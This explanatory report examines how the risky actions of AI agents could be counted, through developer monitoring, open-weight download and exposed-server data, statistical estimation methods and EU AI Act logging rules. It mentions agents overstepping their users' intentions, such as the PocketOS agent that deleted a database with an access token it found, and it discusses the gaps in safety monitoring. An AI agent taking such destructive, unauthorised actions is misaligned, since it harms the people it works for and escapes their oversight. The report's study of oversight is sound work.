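The new systems give customers detailed alerts and developers brief ones. A developer can count the alerts it receives. If Anthropic received 3,000 alerts in a month and customers confirmed 120 as real misuse, it could publish both numbers. Readers would learn something about how often the software finds misuse and how often it is wrong, but they wouldn't know how much misuse it missed.

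They would know even less about ordinary risky actions, because a well-meant deletion like the retailer's would almost certainly not trigger an alert. The PocketOS deletion might have triggered one, since monitoring for agents that exceed their users' intentions could have caught the agent using an access token it had found. An operator whose agents made 50,000 deletions in a month without any sign of misuse would have no alerts, just like an operator whose agents made no deletions.

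A security team that receives a Safety Case learns which transcripts to look at, but it still needs its own readable logs to count how many similar actions its agents took that month.

These systems could still produce a total with fairly small changes. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, much of the content that ZDR used to delete now exists for at least 30 days, and the developer's software already reads it. The same software could count the tool calls that delete data, make payments or send messages, and report the counts each month along with the alerts. Anthropic could add up its customers' counts without seeing a prompt, and statistical methods could hide each customer's contribution. The total would count requests rather than completed actions, and it would leave out services that the system doesn't cover.

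However, customers would have to agree to this. They accepted the new systems on the understanding that software would look for serious misuse, and Abdullahi reports that Anthropic may use the stored data only for automated safety monitoring. A bank might reasonably say that counting its routine payments is not safety monitoring, particularly if Anthropic could learn from the count how much business the bank was doing.

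## Open-weight models run on private hardware

Anthropic and OpenAI can negotiate with customers over records because each request has to reach a server that they or a cloud partner run. An operator that downloads an open-weight model doesn't need that server. The model is a file of numbers that the operator's own software loads and runs, and the file can't send data by itself. Unless somebody has built reporting into that software, the model's developer doesn't receive the requests or tool calls, and doesn't find out whether the operator ever used the model.

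The operator can also copy the file to a hundred machines, compress it to fit a cheaper computer, or train it further on its own data. Many people publish their altered versions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, retrain and repackage other developers' models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an online group that republishes models in compressed form, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek at 9.6%. A developer that counted only downloads of its own files would miss copies like these.

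### Three places to run the same model

Suppose the kitchen appliance retailer moves its assistant to an open-weight model. What records other companies have of the deletion would then depend on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who else has a record of the model's use | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial platform that runs the model for its customers | The platform | The instructions and both tool calls, for as long as its terms allow |
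| A server that the retailer rents from a cloud company | The cloud company | The account, the type of machine, the hours and the amount of network traffic, but normally no prompts |
| The retailer's own machines | Nobody | Nothing |

A commercial platform can see about as much of what an open-weight model does as it can of a closed one. A company that only rents out servers sees much less. It can tell that a retailer paid for a powerful machine for a month, but not whether the model running on it deleted customer records or translated product manuals.

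Even if the retailer uses its own machines, a bank or storage company may record the action, but not that a model was involved.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how open-weight use divides between these three arrangements. Treating all of it as invisible would exaggerate the problem, perhaps by a lot.

### Download counts

Hugging Face publishes a download count for each model it hosts. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. If downloads measured use, a researcher could learn a lot about it by tracking a few hundred models.

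*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and put their cumulative downloads at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. It counts any request to Hugging Face for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated programs, so the total does not show how much agents do with the models. A software company that tests its product 40 times a day and fetches a fresh copy of a model each time would add 14,600 downloads a year, even if no agent ever ran. A hospital that downloads the same model once, copies it to 50 servers and runs agents on them for two years would add one download.

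Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which let them remove some of the repeat downloads. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, so the software company's 14,600 would fall to 365. They also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For some of their results, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. For example, one program for running models automatically downloaded a small, old model called OPT-125M as part of its tests.

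The one-year rule probably also removes some real use. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so by May 2025 the rule would have excluded every new download of the original version. But a study of exposed servers, described below, found that version online on 360 of the 362 days it had data for, up to February 2026.

Filtering the download data can't reveal the hospital's 50 servers. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that a large deployment can count as a single download, and that cloud companies may serve many customers from their own copies of a model. They argue that the trends still hold because downloads correlate strongly with the other usage evidence they examined. That is a good reason to trust downloads on their report's main question, whether Chinese models have overtaken American ones. It doesn't help with counting actions, because downloads could rise sixfold while tool calls per download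 rose or fell by any amount.

### Usage shares and surveys

*State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens that the company OpenRouter routed to open and closed models, and describes them as a representative cross-section of how people use language models. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter as a source but decided against it. They say its users and models are limited, and it leans towards models that people can't reach through an API elsewhere.

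The second view seems closer to the truth. People in China used more than 100 trillion tokens in a single day, according to the official figure for March 2026. Whatever OpenRouter's users are like, all of their requests go to models that a company hosts for them, so the figures can't include any requests that the retailer handles on its own machines.

Surveys could at least reach some of the operators that use private hardware, but they would still mostly count firms instead of actions.

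### Scans for exposed servers

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it has no built-in password. The standard instructions for installing it with Docker, a tool for packaging software, also make it accept requests over every network connection. Researchers can find exposed servers by trying Ollama's port at every public internet address.

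Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this search every day for a year for *Ollama in the Wild*. *Silent Brothers* reports a similar search that security researchers at SentinelLABS ran with Censys, a company that scans the internet.

| | Xu and colleagues | SentinelLABS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February 2025 to February 2026, with 362 days of data | 293 days |
| Servers found | 152,137 internet addresses | 175,108 hosts |
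| Briefly exposed | 26.4% seen on one day only | 36% seen once only |
| Persistent | 10.3% seen on at least 90 days | 13% seen more than 100 times |

The totals overstate how many servers are running at any one time. Xu and colleagues found about 13,000 on an average day, and half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. The totals also count addresses rather than machines, so if a broadband company gave a home server a new address every week, that server could be counted 52 times in a year.

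According to SentinelLABS, 48% of the hosts advertised support for tool calls, which it takes as a sign that their owners had set them up to act. That inference may be too strong, because the label shows only that a model can generate a request for a tool. The software that carries out the request could be on another computer, or the owner may never have written any. Xu and colleagues deliberately sent no prompts and requested only each server's list of models and version number. Their year of daily scans therefore produced a good record of which models were available, but not of what the models did.

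Many of the exposed servers aren't on private hardware. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for nearly 47% of Xu and colleagues' observations, and those companies would at least know who was renting the machines. The scans also miss servers that sit behind firewalls or password-protected gateways, use a different port, or use the newer IPv6 addresses. A bank with a competent IT department would normally appear in neither study on any day. Statistical methods that estimate missing cases from the overlap between lists can't correct for this, because they can't account for servers that had no chance of being listed.

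SentinelLABS warns that criminals can send work to exposed servers for free while the owners pay for the electricity. If an agent used a model on someone's home computer this way to write fraudulent emails, any log of the requests would be on that computer, and its owner wouldn't know to look for it.

Different indicators can suggest very different levels of use for the same developer's models. Meta's share of the tokens used by OpenRouter's leading open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, although OpenRouter gave figures only for the ten most used models each month. Over roughly the same period, four of the ten models that Xu and colleagues saw most often were versions of Meta's Llama. People who set up their own server seem to keep the same model on it, whereas they could switch models through a routing company such as OpenRouter by changing a line of text.

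### What the hardware allows

Hardware limits how much a model can do. A server that generates 2,000 tokens a second would produce about 63 billion tokens if it ran all year. If each tool call takes 1,000 tokens, including the reasoning before it, the server could make at most about 63 million calls in that year.

That limit assumes the server never stops. At 1% utilisation, it would make 630,000 calls, as many as a home computer that writes 20 tokens a second without a break. Knowing which machine an operator has is therefore little help in estimating how many calls it makes, unless we also know how busy it is.

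The figure of 1,000 tokens per call is also a guess. If an agent can make calls with 100 tokens each, the limit rises to 630 million, and if the server only summarises documents, it makes no calls. On an average day, 13,000 servers are exposed. If each can write 2,000 tokens a second, which is generous, the original assumptions give about 820 billion calls a year at full use and 8 billion at 1%.

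Sales of AI chips could be used to set a rough upper limit on the activity of open-weight agents worldwide. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. But these chips are also used to train models and to run closed ones, and sales figures don't separate these uses. The figures may also leave out the laptops and gaming computers on which many people run small models. The limit would be far too high from the start, and it would rise every year even if nobody ran any more agents.

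A limit on a computer's output can still rule out some claims. If a shop that owned only the home computer above were accused of using agents to send 10 million messages in a year, the agents would have had to write each message and its tool call in about 63 tokens. An investigator could reasonably ask whether the messages came from another computer.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

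The actions missing from the count matter more if privately run models can do most of what closed models can. Researchers usually express the difference in capability as a lag, which is the time since the best closed models first performed as well as the best open-weight models do now.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general capability. On this index, open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an earlier estimate of about three months, from October 2025, and a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, from October 2026. The leading open-weight model in the cybersecurity comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

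The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks, including one that takes 32 steps to attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but on the 32-step attack it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

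Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months and AISI's of four to seven suggest that the gap is a matter of months. They come from different tests and different models, so they don't show that it has widened since the summer. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so it evidently thought the model was capable enough to be dangerous. Epoch AI later used the model to create working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

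A lag of a few months hardly matters for ordinary accidents, since a weaker agent can also delete the wrong 4,100 customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysts' newsletter, argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks for which businesses pay Anthropic. If so, businesses have more reason to run agents on models like these, and a larger share of risky actions could happen where outsiders can't see them.

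But the strongest open-weight models are hard to run at home. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, while about three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data are of models with fewer than 10 billion. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

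The most capable open-weight models therefore probably run mostly on commercial platforms and rented servers, where another company has some record. Private machines probably run mostly smaller models, which may make more mistakes per action. Multiplying a guess at the number of private actions by a rate of harm measured on closed models could easily underestimate the harm. But a government, a large bank or a well-funded criminal group can buy enough hardware for the largest models, and a few agents on that hardware could matter more than a great many on laptops.

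### Whether open release makes the total unknowable

Critics of open release argue that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the means of observing it. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and banning users all require control over who has access, which a developer can't regain once people have the weights. SentinelLABS makes the same point about models that people compress, retrain and build into systems "the releasing lab will never observe". If enough agents run this way, no one can calculate the total number of risky actions, even with the large developers' figures.

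Defenders of open-weight models can reply that the operator can still see everything. A retailer that runs its own model can log every prompt, tool call and result, as well as the model's full reasoning, which some developers of closed models hide. Privacy is also a benefit, as AISI says, since a hospital could let an agent read patients' records without sending them to another company. Closed models have hardly led to a total count of risky actions either. PocketOS lost its database to an agent that ran on a closed model, and many platforms keep no content from requests to closed models.

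Owners who can keep logs may not do so. Xu and colleagues followed addresses whose version of Ollama was too old to include a particular security fix. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% had installed a fixed version, while many others had disappeared. People who leave a known security hole open for months may not have set up careful logging. But these owners had exposed their servers to the internet, and a hospital's IT department is probably more diligent.

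The comparison with closed models is fair today, but the gap would be harder to close for private hardware. A hosting platform that doesn't count risky actions now could start next week and cover thousands of operators at once. For private hardware, somebody would have to find each operator and persuade or compel it to count.

The public argument is mostly about attacks, not about counting risky actions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July intrusion. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do. Both make claims about how many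 attacks and defences open-weight models will carry out, and those numbers are hardest to check when the models run on private hardware.

Much of the missing information could be collected. A government could require a hospital or a bank to report its agents' deletions and payments wherever the model runs. It could not do the same with someone who downloaded the weights and runs them on a home computer without telling anyone.

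## Estimating a total from partial records

Anyone who wanted a total count of risky actions would have to estimate it from records that overlap, miss some actions and contain mistakes. Statisticians who count wild animals, disease cases and crime victims face the same problems, and most of their methods need only simple arithmetic. The numbers in the worked examples here are invented unless a source is named.

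### Removing duplicates

Suppose a developer that hosts its own model records 900,000 deletions in a month, and a group of operators records 600,000. Adding the two gives 1.5 million. But the operators use this developer's model for much of their work, so 400,000 deletions are on both lists. The number of different deletions is

> 900,000 + 600,000 − 400,000 = 1,100,000

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a paper on counting deaths in the Gaza conflict, gives the same rule for two lists of people.

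If nobody knows how much the lists overlap, the total could be anywhere from 900,000, if the developer has every deletion that the operators have, to 1.5 million, if the lists share no deletions. That range is narrow enough for some purposes, but if ten parties each reported 500,000 deletions, the total could be anywhere from 500,000 to 5 million.

To find the overlap, someone has to recognise that two records describe the same deletion, and both parties have to count in the same unit. Matching is easy if the records share an identifier, such as a random number that the developer attaches to every tool call and the operators copy into their logs. Otherwise, whoever compares the lists has to rely on details like the time, the account and the name of the tool. Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, call such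 details quasi-identifiers and describe two mistakes that result from using them: missing a true match and linking unrelated records. An operator's clock that runs two minutes fast could cause hundreds of missed matches, and two agents that each delete a file in the same second could cause a false match.

Duplicates can make up most of a count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched the OECD's incident monitor for US cases in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases were left after it removed duplicates and articles about the general pattern. One cause of duplicates is that the monitor groups news articles over four days, so an article about a lawsuit months later can be counted as a new incident.

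Privacy rules can make it harder to check whether records have been matched correctly. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* combined two lists of deaths, but strict anonymity rules for one of the databases made the matches very hard to check. A developer with zero data retention would have a similar problem, because it would have deleted the text that could show whether two records describe the same action.

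### Estimating what neither list contains

The overlap between two lists of incidents is also evidence about how many both missed. Suppose a database built from press reports has 120 incidents for a year, and a registry of companies' disclosures has 80. If 24 incidents are in both, the two together contain 176 different incidents.

The press database has 24 of the registry's 80 incidents, or 30%. If the registry is a fair cross-section of all incidents, the press database should have about 30% of those too. Its 120 incidents would then be 30% of the total:

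> 120 × 80 / 24 = 400

By this estimate, 224 incidents are in neither list. The method's name, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many in a second catch are marked. The method is also useful for counting people who are hard to survey. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) describes how the UK Home Office used a version with several lists to estimate that the country had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013.

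An estimate based on 24 matches is rough. *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa*, a study of crash victims in Bamako, uses a slightly different formula that is less affected by small numbers, and a second formula to calculate the uncertainty. Applied to the example, these formulas give about 391 incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 280 to 500.

Matching errors can distort the estimate more than chance does. If whoever compares the lists recognises only 12 of the 24 matches, the estimate doubles to 120 × 80 / 12 = 800. The Bamako formulas would then give an interval of about 410 to 1,095, which excludes 400. The interval allows for chance in which incidents reached the lists, but not for missed matches. False matches lower the estimate, and 24 of them on top of the 24 real ones would cut it from 400 to 200.

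*Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) deals with this by having someone carefully recheck a random sample. Suppose an expert rechecks 30 of the press database's 120 incidents and finds three matches that the original comparison missed. Scaled up to all 120, that suggests 12 missed matches, which brings the overlap back to 24 and the estimate back to 400. In Račinskij's simulations, the correction removed nearly all of the bias, but the standard error was two to three times as large as with perfect matching.

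The simple formula depends on five assumptions, which Račinskij sets out. Each could easily fail for AI incidents.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists cover the same fixed set of incidents | The registry also includes incidents from the following year | Too high |
| Being on one list doesn't change the chance of being on the other | Journalists find incidents by reading companies' disclosures | Too low |
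| On at least one list, every incident has the same chance of appearing | Dramatic incidents are more likely to reach both lists | Too low |
| Neither list has duplicates or false entries | The press database includes 30 stories that weren't real incidents | Too high |
| All matches are correct | Two reports of one incident use different company names | Too high |

False entries are easy to overlook because they look like real incidents that appear on only one list. If only one list has false entries, the estimate can be corrected by multiplying it by the share of that list's entries that are genuine, according to a result cited in *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*. If 30 of the 120 press incidents were false, three-quarters would be genuine, and the correct estimate would be 300 instead of 400.

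The estimate can be far too low when some incidents are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in a year, of which 100 are dramatic and 900 are quiet. Each list independently includes 60% of the dramatic ones and 10% of the quiet ones. Each then has 150 incidents, with 45 on both, and the formula gives 150 × 150 / 45 = 500, half the true number. Estimating the two groups separately fixes this, since 60 × 60 / 36 = 100 and 90 × 90 / 9 = 900. The Bamako study similarly ran separate estimates by severity of injury, type of road user and other characteristics. But this requires knowing which characteristics affect the chance of being recorded, and both lists must include them.

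The two largest incident databases would be a poor pair to use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* says they probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. It also says that before an incident reaches any such database, someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and decide whether the incident is in scope. If half of the incidents reaching each of the first four steps got past it, only one in 16 would be there for either database to find. At best, the overlap between the databases could be used to estimate the number of these reported incidents.

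One way to make the lists independent is to use a random sample as one of them. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) describes this approach for disease surveillance. For AI incidents, investigators could choose operators at random and examine each one's records and systems thoroughly. Whether journalists had heard of an operator's incidents would not affect its chance of being chosen. If nine of the 30 incidents the investigators found were in the press database, they could estimate that the database contains about 30% of all incidents.

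The lottery still needs a list of operators to draw from. *Female sex workers population size estimation in Rwanda* states the underlying requirement that every member of the population have some chance of being encountered. If another 300 incidents happened on private hardware and the owners told nobody, the lists would still contain 120 and 80 incidents with 24 in common. The estimate would still be 400, but the true total would be 700. No check on the two lists could reveal the difference, because the 300 incidents would leave both lists unchanged.

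Capture-recapture is harder to use for all risky actions than for incidents. With 900,000 deletions on the developer's list and 600,000 on the operators' list, it gives a total of 1.35 million, which suggests that 250,000 are on neither list. But the developer records nearly every request to its own model and none to other models, so a deletion's chance of being on its list is either close to 100% or zero. The estimate could still be right if the operators' list catches the same share of deletions whatever model an agent uses. That share is 44% for the developer's model, but it might be lower for other models, perhaps because people who run agents at home rarely keep logs. If it were only 10%, the 200,000 deletions that only the operators recorded would imply 2 million deletions by agents using other models, and the true total would be 2.9 million.

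### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Nobody can read a million tool calls, so a count normally relies on a classifier to decide which ones are risky. Suppose 1,000 of the million (0.1%) really are risky, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

> 900 correct flags + 9,990 false alarms = 10,890

Although the classifier is right about 99% of the time, the count is almost 11 times too high because nearly all the calls are harmless.

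Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, because medical tests make the same two kinds of mistake. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. The flagged share consists of the true cases that the test catches plus the false alarms among everyone else. Solving for the true share gives

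> true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (share of true cases caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is the true rate. The estimate is exact because the example gives the classifier's exact error rates, which in practice someone has to measure.

If the person making the correction believes the false-alarm rate is 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate falls from 0.10% to about 0.04%, or from 1,000 risky calls to about 440. If they believe it is 1.1%, the estimate is slightly negative. Edwards and colleagues explain that a result below zero means the assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. A reader who saw only the zero might think there were no risky calls.

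An error in the share of risky calls caught matters much less here. Someone who believed the share was 80% when it was 90% would estimate a total of about 1,130.

To know the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points, someone would have to check about 150,000 harmless calls by hand. Even then, the estimate could be anywhere from about 440 to 1,560. Edwards and colleagues' paper shows the same problem with real data. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. But the false-alarm rate came from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive, so the corrected figure had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the figure.

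Checking the flagged calls takes much less work. In the example, about 8% of the 10,890 flagged calls are actually risky. A person who read 1,000 of them at random would find about 83 risky ones, and could estimate that the classifier had caught 900 in all, give or take about 190. Dividing by 90%, the share of risky calls the classifier catches, gives the total of 1,000. In two studies that the French review mentions, people examined the medical records of every case the databases had identified, which was feasible because each study had only a little over 200 cases.

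Checking flagged calls doesn't reveal how many risky calls the classifier missed. In the example, it missed 100 among 989,110 unflagged calls, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 calls on average to find one. Testing the classifier on calls already known to be risky is more practical, but these may be easier to recognise than those in real use.

The error rates also have to be measured on calls similar to those being counted. If a developer measured them on coding agents and its customers then began using agents to pay invoices, both rates could change without anyone noticing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using the Rogan-Gladen correction when language models grade other models' work, and estimating the error rates from human-labelled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable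 when the grading model is barely more likely to flag true cases than other cases.

No correction is possible if the classifier never flags anything, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the classifier's error rates. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, the system's automatic check reported no failures, but human review found 23 defects.

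The language model that graded the conversations had often flagged the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these counted as a failure because the check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The study covers one company's agent and computer-generated conversations, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, a report of zero risky actions is hard to interpret without knowing what would have been counted.

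### Pooling records without any harm

Expected harm depends on how often risky actions cause harm as well as how many there are, and an operator with a clean record can put an upper bound on that rate. Suppose its agents have taken 100,000 risky actions without causing harm. If each action independently had a chance *p* of causing harm, the probability of a clean record would be (1 − *p*) to the power of 100,000. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 100,000 and is lower for any higher rate, so the 95% upper bound is about 3 in 100,000.

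By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. If ten operators each record 100,000 actions with no risky ones, each has an upper bound of 3 in 100,000. Pooling their records gives a million actions and lowers the bound to 3 in a million. The operators have to share their counts to get this improvement. If each reports only its own bound, an outsider who averages the ten bounds still gets 3 in 100,000.

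Showing that the rate is below the earlier example of 1 in 10 million would require 30 million harmless actions. An operator whose agents take 20,000 actions a year would need 1,500 years to collect that many, but 1,500 such operators could do it together in one year.

Pooling can mislead if only operators with clean records take part. Suppose 20 operators each take 100,000 actions and the true rate of harm is 10 per million actions. Each operator has about a 37% chance of causing no harm, so about seven will have clean records. If those seven pool their 700,000 actions, they get an upper bound of about 4 per million, less than half the true rate. Operators therefore have to agree to take part before they know their results for the year.

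*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on its finding of none. If operators notice only half of the harm their agents do, the upper bound on the rate of harm after a million actions with no known harm is 6 in a million. A record can also show no harm because it ended too early, as the kitchen retailer's would have if it had ended after two weeks.

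The biggest problem is probably that the records are not independent. Suppose all the operators use the same model, and it has a flaw that has no effect in most years. A million harmless actions in one year are almost no evidence about that flaw, because they amount to one trial. Adding ten more operators with the same model would not add any trials. Pooling records from different models and over many years would help more, but few models stay in use for very long.

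### Adding up counts without revealing them

Operators may refuse to share even a count because it shows how busy they are. Secure aggregation lets a group calculate its total without anyone seeing the individual figures. Suppose three banks want to know how many payments their agents made in total. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one bank adds to its count and the other subtracts.

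| Bank | True count | Secret numbers | What the bank sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +512 (shared with B), +208 (shared with C) | 760 |
| B | 70 | −512 (shared with A), +655 (shared with C) | 213 |
| C | 90 | −208 (shared with A), −655 (shared with B) | −773 |
| Total | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The collector sees only 760, 213 and −773, which add up to the right total because the secret numbers cancel out. Real systems use much larger random numbers and need a way to recover if a bank drops out halfway, since its secret numbers would then not cancel.

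The collector can't check the banks' counts. If bank B counts test payments by mistake, the total is wrong and nobody can see why. Secure aggregation also doesn't remove duplicates. If a developer and an operator both include the same deletion, the total counts it twice, and the collector has no individual records to compare. The participants could agree that only one party reports each action. They could also use private set intersection, which lets two parties count the identifiers their lists share without showing each other the lists, but this again requires shared identifiers.

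Even a correct total can reveal one firm's count. If banks A and B share their counts with each other, they can subtract both from the total of 200 to get bank C's. Suppose a large group of firms publishes a total of 41.2 million payments one month and 38.9 million the next, and everyone knows that one firm has left. If little else changed, that firm's agents were making about 2.3 million payments a month.

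Differential privacy protects against this by adding random noise to the published total. The noise must be large enough that the result would look much the same with or without the protected item. A setting usually written as ε determines how strict the protection is. At ε = 1, adding or removing the protected item changes the probability of any particular published figure by at most a factor of about 2.7.

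The amount of noise depends on how much the protected item can change the total. A single action changes the total by one, so the usual method at ε = 1 adds noise with an average size of one, and the error is no more than three 95% of the time. A count of 1,100,000 might come out as 1,100,002, so hiding whether any particular deletion took place has almost no effect on accuracy.

To hide a firm that may contribute up to a million actions, the noise has to be a million times larger than the noise needed to hide a single action. The average error is a million, and 95% of the time the error is no more than 3 million. Noise this large would make a total of 1.1 million useless, and the published figure could easily be negative. But it would hardly matter in a total of a billion, where 3 million is 0.3%.

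The noise must be large enough to hide the largest firm's contribution, even if most firms are small. If 50,000 firms each contributed no more than 20,000 actions, the error in their total of a billion would usually be below 60,000. Capping every contribution at 20,000 would allow larger firms to be included without more noise, but a firm with a million actions would count as 20,000, making the total 980,000 too low. Large firms could instead accept less protection or publish their figures separately.

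Each additional total published weakens the protection. If a firm takes part every month, someone who studies all 12 totals from a year learns more about it than they would from one. On the simplest calculation, protecting the firm as well over the year as for a single total requires 12 times as much noise in each month's total. An annual count of a large industry is therefore much easier to protect than a weekly count of a small one.

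### What each method can and can't close

| Gap | Method | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several parties record the same action | Removing duplicates | Shared identifiers or reliable matching | Actions that nobody recorded |
| Two lists both miss some incidents | Capture-recapture | Independent lists and accurate matches | Incidents that could never reach either list |
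| A classifier flags the wrong actions | Rogan-Gladen correction | Well-measured error rates for the same kind of traffic | Very rare actions, unless people can read some of the flagged ones |
| Each operator has too little experience to know its rate of harm | Pooling | Counts from all participants, including those that caused harm | Flaws that all the agents share |
| Firms won't reveal their counts | Secure aggregation and differential privacy | Honest figures from many firms | Wrong or duplicated figures, and small groups with one very large member |

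These methods can be combined. A developer's software could count flagged deletions inside each customer's own storage, reviewers at each customer could check a sample and correct the count, and secure aggregation could add up the corrected counts. Duplicates and individual firms' classifier errors have to be corrected before the counts are added up, because nobody can find them in a single total.

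When only some developers publish data, an analyst can use it to estimate the total for all of them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* did this for conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The paper applied this percentage to an estimate of all US chatbot users, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It rates its confidence as medium, partly because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over those two years, so any difference between OpenAI's users and other companies' users now affects the estimate more.

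The same could be done for agents. If a developer with 40% of the market reported 40 million deletions, a simple estimate for the whole market would be 100 million. If the other developers' customers made half as many deletions for the same amount of use, the true total would be 70 million. An error of 30 million is tolerable if the alternative is no figure at all.

Researchers have almost no records from private hardware to extrapolate from. The framework recommends giving no estimate when the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest, and treats the inability to estimate as a finding. Even for exposed Ollama servers, which researchers could find, rough estimates ranged from 8 billion to 820 billion tool calls a year. Shorter calls could raise the upper figure to over 8 trillion, about a thousand times the lower one.

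## Record-keeping duties, incident reports and proposals for a common count

Anyone estimating the total number of risky actions AI systems take has to rely on whatever records companies keep and choose to share. A law could require companies to keep better records, or to report their counts to someone who adds them up. The main AI laws so far require better records but not reports of total counts. Under these laws, companies keep their own logs and report individual incidents, and authorities can inspect one company at a time.

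### Logs that stay with the company

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has the most detailed rules on records. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring (listed in Annex III) and parts of products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I).

Suppose a software company sells a hiring agent to 300 employers. Under the Act, the company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. The agent must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the agent after sale (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*). Under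 Article 26(6), deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Six months is much longer than the 30 days that some hosting platforms keep requests. It would have been long enough for OpenAI to find the Medicare intrusion and for Anthropic to find its three incidents. But if the 300 employers run the agent in their own cloud accounts, the provider may not control any logs, and the records will be split among all 300 of them.

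The records may also be hard to add together. Article 12 lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. That list includes the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a hiring agent, one employer could log a line per applicant and another a line per session, and both could comply.

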